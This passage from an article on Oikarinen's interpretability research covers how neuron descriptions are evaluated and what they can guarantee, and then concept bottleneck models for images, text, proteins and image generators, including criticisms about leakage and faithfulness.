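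According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the new sampling cuts the number of images needed about 13-fold, and the pooling cuts the ratings per image about threefold. Together they reduce the cost of evaluating 1,000 descriptions from about $90,000 to $2,160. The 2025 version reported a larger saving, from $108,000 to $720, but with an estimated error rate of 13% and a validation test on half as many neurons.

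The main study compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. INVERT describes neurons with class labels, and MAIA, a language-model agent, can examine, generate and edit images. For a fair comparison, Linear Explanations could use only one concept per neuron. The scores are average correlations.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 |
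| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.090 |

Describe-and-Dissect had clearly beaten CLIP-Dissect when raters saw only the top images, but now ranked below it. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models focus too much on the top images and vary more in quality. Linear Explanations is the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations. Its lead should be treated with some caution, because SigLIP helped both to write its descriptions and to pool the ratings. When the researchers pooled the ratings without SigLIP's estimates, Linear Explanations still ranked first, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant.

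When the researchers repeated the simulation test on ResNet-50 with one concept per neuron, the method's score fell from 0.38 to 0.24, so most of its lead over CLIP-Dissect on that model had come from using more concepts. On ViT-B/16, the method kept most of its lead. Even the best scores in the human study are low, so a single concept leaves most of the variation in a typical neuron's activations unexplained.

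### Guarantees and their assumptions

In December 2025, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, who had also developed NeuronEval, released *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They called the earlier framework a good starting point but wrote that "rigorous theoretical analysis is still lacking". They noticed that describing a neuron resembles machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that matches human labels, while a description method searches for a concept that matches a neuron. This let them adapt existing theory about how well results on a sample carry over to new data.

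Their first guarantee concerns faithfulness, meaning whether the chosen concept really matches the neuron or only seems to on the probing dataset. It assumes a finite list of concepts and images sampled independently from the population of interest. For accuracy, the chosen concept's true score then falls short of the best available by at most

2 × √( ln(2C / δ) / (2n) )

where C is the number of concepts, n is the number of images and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 20,000 concepts, 50,000 images and a 5% chance of failure, the margin is about 0.023.

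A margin of 0.023 is of little use for accuracy, because a rare concept can be the wrong description and still score above 0.99. For IoU, which passes the sanity checks, only images that activate the neuron or show the concept count toward n. With 500 such images for each concept compared, the margin grows to about 0.23, and halving it would take four times as many images.

The second guarantee concerns stability, or whether another probing dataset would give the same description. Yan and colleagues create new datasets by sampling from the original, allowing the same image to appear more than once. They run the description method on each dataset and collect the most frequent answers until these cover, for example, 95 of 100 runs, which gives a set of candidate concepts instead of a single answer. In tests on ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable answers than CLIP-Dissect, perhaps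 because it uses the position of the activations. CLIP-Dissect's answers were more varied and included abstract words such as "bibliographic", but it sometimes found concepts that Network Dissection had missed.

The guarantee is a lower limit on the chance that this set contains the right concept. It requires the right concept to be on the list and to match the neuron better than every other concept by some fixed margin. For a set covering 95 of 100 runs, the limit is 99.6% if each run has a 1% chance of going wrong, but only about 44% if that chance is 5%. In practice, nobody knows the margin that determines a run's chance of going wrong, and a neuron with no simple explanation may have no right concept at all.

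Neither guarantee applies to the attack from 2023, because a company that alters its images is not supplying a fair sample. The same problem arises without an attacker when the probing images are of a different kind from those the network will process.

### What the tests leave out

All these tests measure which inputs activate a neuron, not how the neuron affects the model's output. Oikarinen and colleagues describe this as possibly the framework's most significant limitation. A neuron could respond perfectly to dogs but have no effect on later layers. The description "dog" would get a perfect score on every metric, even though removing the neuron wouldn't change the model's output.

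Yan and colleagues give the example of a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. A description might say that a neuron detects cloudy areas of the lung when it actually responds to markings added by a particular hospital. Better tests of the description could expose that mistake, but showing whether the neuron causes the diagnosis requires changing its activation and observing the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* includes such a test, called intervention scoring, which rates how interpretable the effects of changing a unit are. The test in *Linear Explanations* that replaced real activations with predicted ones also measured effects on the network.

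Describing every neuron correctly might still not be the best way to explain a network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared single neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. The principal components captured more of what the network does and were easier for people to understand.

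## Building models that predict through named concepts

Describing a neuron after training works only if the neuron has a role people can put into words, and many neurons may not. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by fixing the roles in advance. It first scores a set of named concepts, such as "red head" or "long beak", and then predicts only from those scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name, although some earlier models had worked the same way. On the paper's tasks, such models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. If a model wrongly scored a bird as having a red head, a user could correct that score and get a new prediction.

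The early models needed someone to record which concepts appear in each training image. CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, has labels for 312 concepts per image, or about 1.8 million labels for its 5,900 training images. Accuracy was also a problem, especially on harder datasets. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) wrote in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that the models often did worse than unrestricted networks, which gave people less reason to use them. Their version kept an existing network and trained only the layers on top. It could take concepts from other labeled datasets or from text, but the text option worked only if the network was CLIP's own image encoder.

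### Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models

During the internship with the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Oikarinen developed a method that needs no concept labels and works with any image network. The co-authors were Weng and two IBM researchers, Subhro Das and Lam Nguyen. The method of Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, has four steps:

1. GPT-3, a language model, proposes concepts for each class, and filters remove the poor ones.
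2. CLIP scores every training image against every concept, and the program records the existing network's features for the same images.
3. The program trains a concept layer on top of those features, with one neuron per concept, to match CLIP's scores.
4. It trains a final layer that predicts the class from a small number of concepts.

In the first step, GPT-3 lists the most important features for recognizing a class, things often seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. For "goldfish", the features included "bright orange color" and "a long, flowing tail". The table tracks one run on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for which GPT-3 proposed 177 concepts.

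| The filter removes concepts that | Example | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| are longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| nearly repeat a class name | "a car" (class: automobile) | 164 |
| nearly repeat another concept | "the ocean" (kept: "the sea") | 154 |
| CLIP barely detects in the training images | "a mechanic" | 147 |
| the concept layer fails to learn | "a coffee mug" | 142 |

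The filters hardly affect accuracy, but they make the explanations more useful. Without them, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car".

Each neuron in the concept layer is a weighted sum of the network's features. Training adjusts the weights until the neuron's activations follow CLIP's scores for its concept. CLIP-Dissect's usual measure of a match is not differentiable, so training cannot use it to adjust the weights. Oikarinen and colleagues designed a replacement called cos cubed. It rescales the activations and CLIP's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cubes every number and takes the cosine similarity. An image one standard deviation above the mean then counts as 1 and an image three above counts as 27, so the strongest activations matter most.

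The final layer calculates a score for each class:

class score = w₁ × concept₁ + w₂ × concept₂ + … + constant

A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. Each product in the sum is one concept's contribution to the decision. For a photo of a red-headed woodpecker, the largest contribution came from "a red head", and the absence of "a rosy breast" also supported the prediction.

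The table gives accuracy on five datasets. Places365 consists of scenes. The "sparse" network has no concepts, but its final layer has the same limit on weights.

| Dataset | Concepts | Original network | Sparse network | Label-free model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% |
| CUB | 211 | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
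| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

The label-free model was the first concept bottleneck model to work on a dataset as large as ImageNet. It is 2.4 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the original network, and much of this loss comes from limiting the weights. Without the limit, accuracy on Places365 rises to 48.25%, almost the same as the original network's, but each decision depends on too many concepts for a person to follow.

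### Correcting an error by hand

Because the final layer is readable, a person can sometimes repair it. The ImageNet model labeled a photo of a hamper as a shopping basket. The concepts it scored highest included "a basket", "made of rope or string" and "a fishing net", which looked right, so the fault was in the weights. Hampers are more often woven than shopping baskets, so Oikarinen and colleagues raised the weight from "made of rope or string" to "hamper" and lowered its weight to "shopping basket" by the same amount:

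change in each weight = (gap + margin) / (2 × concept score)

The gap is the wrong class's lead over the right one, and the margin is the lead the right class should have after the edit. If the gap were 1.0, the margin 0.5 and the concept score 3, each weight would change by 0.25. The score for "hamper" would rise by 0.75 and that for "shopping basket" would fall by the same amount, putting "hamper" ahead by 0.5.

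Five such edits changed ten of the layer's 4.5 million weights. They corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong, raising overall accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. On the ten classes involved, accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points. The gains could be smaller on new images, because these were the edits that helped on the validation set. Editing weights can't fix a wrong concept score or supply a missing concept.

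In a crowdsourced study, raters gave the concept neurons 3.91 out of 5 for how well they matched their names, compared with 3.65 for ordinary ResNet-50 neurons with descriptions from CLIP-Dissect. But the raters saw only the ten images that activated each neuron most, so the scores mostly reflect recall.

Oikarinen and colleagues warned that the method depends on CLIP and may do poorly in specialized fields such as medicine, where they recommended using human labels if these exist. An outside group has since applied a similar procedure to a chest X-ray dataset without concept labels, using a newer GPT model and a version of CLIP trained on medical images (*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025).

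### Can the concept scores be trusted?

The explanation "a red head" helps only if the neuron with that name detects red heads. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) doubted that neurons match their names even in models trained on human labels. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, they traced the concepts back to the input and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. Label-free models have another source of error because they also learn CLIP's mistakes.

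Weng's lab took up these problems in a later project without Oikarinen, *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024). Srivastava and colleagues found that the label-free models used concepts no image can show, such as "loud music". On CUB, 23% of the top five reasons for a decision were absent concepts, such as "NOT dark wingtips", which reveal little about what the model did detect. The top reasons were also incomplete, since 49% of the predictions changed when they kept only the five largest weights for each class.

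The other main criticism is that concept scores leak information. A score is a number, not a yes or no, and it can carry details that help predict the class but have nothing to do with the concept's name. Even concepts that mean nothing to a person can carry such details. Suppose a network has two features, x and y, and the "concepts" are x + y and x − y. The final layer can recover both features, because half the sum of the concepts is x and half their difference is y.

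Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version for k concepts that are random mixtures of d features. A final layer using these concepts can approximate any linear classifier on the original features. The bound on its expected error is proportional to 1 − k/d, so it reaches zero when k equals d. The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts for ResNet-50's 2,048 features, so its concept layer need not lose any information. Only the limit on weights per class restricts what the model can use.

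They therefore recommend comparing models at a fixed number of concepts per class, such as five. Their method, VLG-CBM, also replaces CLIP's scores with labels from Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around objects that match a text description. VLG-CBM counts a concept as present if it gets a box with enough confidence, and drops concepts that never get one. The table shows accuracy with an average of five concepts per class.

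| Dataset | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |
| ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |

On ImageNet, VLG-CBM is more accurate with five concepts per class than the label-free model is with about 30. But on CUB, a model using random concepts beat the label-free model by 15 points, so high accuracy with five concepts does not prove that the concepts are meaningful.

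VLG-CBM's labels can be wrong because, for each training image, the program searches only for concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. If a bird has a visible orange bill but the list for its species doesn't include one, the program labels the bill absent. The labels therefore contain information about the correct class, which may account for part of the accuracy. Compared with human labels on CUB, Grounding DINO found 97% of the concepts that were present, but 28% of its detections were wrong. Raters only slightly preferred VLG-CBM's explanations to the label-free model's, with an average score of 3.33 on a scale where 3 means no preference.

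Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested both methods on artificial images of single objects whose shape, color and texture they knew. They compared a final layer learned from the data, as usual, with one that applied the correct rule, for example that a red striped square must score high on "red", "striped" and "square". If each concept score measures the concept it is named after, both layers should work.

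| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned final layer | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP (label-free model) | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (label-free model) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned layers are almost perfect in every row, even where the concepts are badly wrong. With VLG-CBM, the correct rule does little better than guessing among the 36 classes. Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts, but VLG-CBM's concept accuracy is still 85% because missing rare concepts hardly lowers accuracy. In the first row, random label errors do little harm because they cancel out in training, but a neuron learns systematic errors, such as labeling a boat wherever there is water.

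This is strong evidence against judging these models by their accuracy, but weaker evidence about how badly they fail on photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failures to the unfamiliar images, which show geometric shapes on white backgrounds. On CIFAR-100, however, they found that random concepts gave about the same accuracy as an equal number of real ones.

Better labels alone may not stop the leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual design trains each unit to predict its concept but does not prevent it from carrying other information. Li and Huai (2026) work on the labels in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimating how uncertain each label from a language model is and accounting for this in training.

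### Language models

Oikarinen also helped bring concept bottlenecks to other kinds of models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applied them to text. Its four authors, all at UC San Diego, were Chung-En Sun, Oikarinen, Berk Ustun and Weng, in that order.

For classification, ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class. A sentence embedding model, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, then scores every training text against every concept. Scoring took about 1.6 hours on the largest datasets. Having a language model judge each pair would have required about 267 million queries for DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries. A correction step then sets negative scores to zero, along with scores for concepts that ChatGPT proposed for a class other than the text's own. The table compares the results with those of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model fine-tuned for each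 task.

| Dataset | Without correction | With correction | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 90.12% | 94.07% | 94.62% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.12% | 98.06% | 97.78% |
| AG News | 90.09% | 94.53% | 95.08% |
| DBpedia | 98.31% | 99.28% | 99.17% |

With the correction, the concept models match the ordinary one to within about half a point. But the correction uses the right answers to change the concept labels, much as VLG-CBM does. If ChatGPT had proposed "good acting" for positive reviews, a negative review that praised the acting would get a zero for that concept, so the neuron might learn to detect positive reviews instead of good acting. Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with a concept layer that can detect toxic requests and lets users steer its answers.

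### Proteins, image generators and continual learning

The protein project was Oikarinen's main collaboration outside Weng's lab after the MIT-IBM internship. Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, of the Prescient Design group at the biotechnology company Genentech, led the work, and Nathan Frey, of the same group, was the last author. Other co-authors came from Guide Labs and New York University. Oikarinen, listed under UC San Diego, was second of eleven authors on the 2024 preprint, *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, and second of eight on the 2025 conference version.

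A protein is a chain of amino acids, which a language model can treat much like text. The model learns by predicting hidden parts of the chain, and each neuron in its concept layer stands for a property of the protein. To design a protein with more or less of a property, a user changes the value of the neuron for that property, and the model generates a new sequence. Ismail and colleagues reported that this changed the chosen property three times as much as the methods they compared it with.

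Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, added concepts to image generators. Oikarinen was fourth of five authors, all at UC San Diego. Earlier methods trained a generator from scratch on real images with concept labels. Kulkarni's team kept an existing generator and trained only the added parts, using no real images and few or no concept labels. They reported that interpretability and control improved by about 25% on average over earlier work, and that training was 4 to 15 times faster. The approach works with generative adversarial networks and diffusion models, two common kinds of image generator.

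Oikarinen was also the second of three authors, with Sin-Han Yang first and Weng last, on *Concept-Driven Continual Learning*, which dblp lists as a 2024 journal article. Continual learning means training a network on a series of tasks without it forgetting earlier ones. *CI-CBM* (2026) cites the article and applies concept bottlenecks to continual learning in which new classes keep arriving. Oikarinen's newest paper on concept bottlenecks, written with Shi, Yan and Weng, is *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which lists Oikarinen third.
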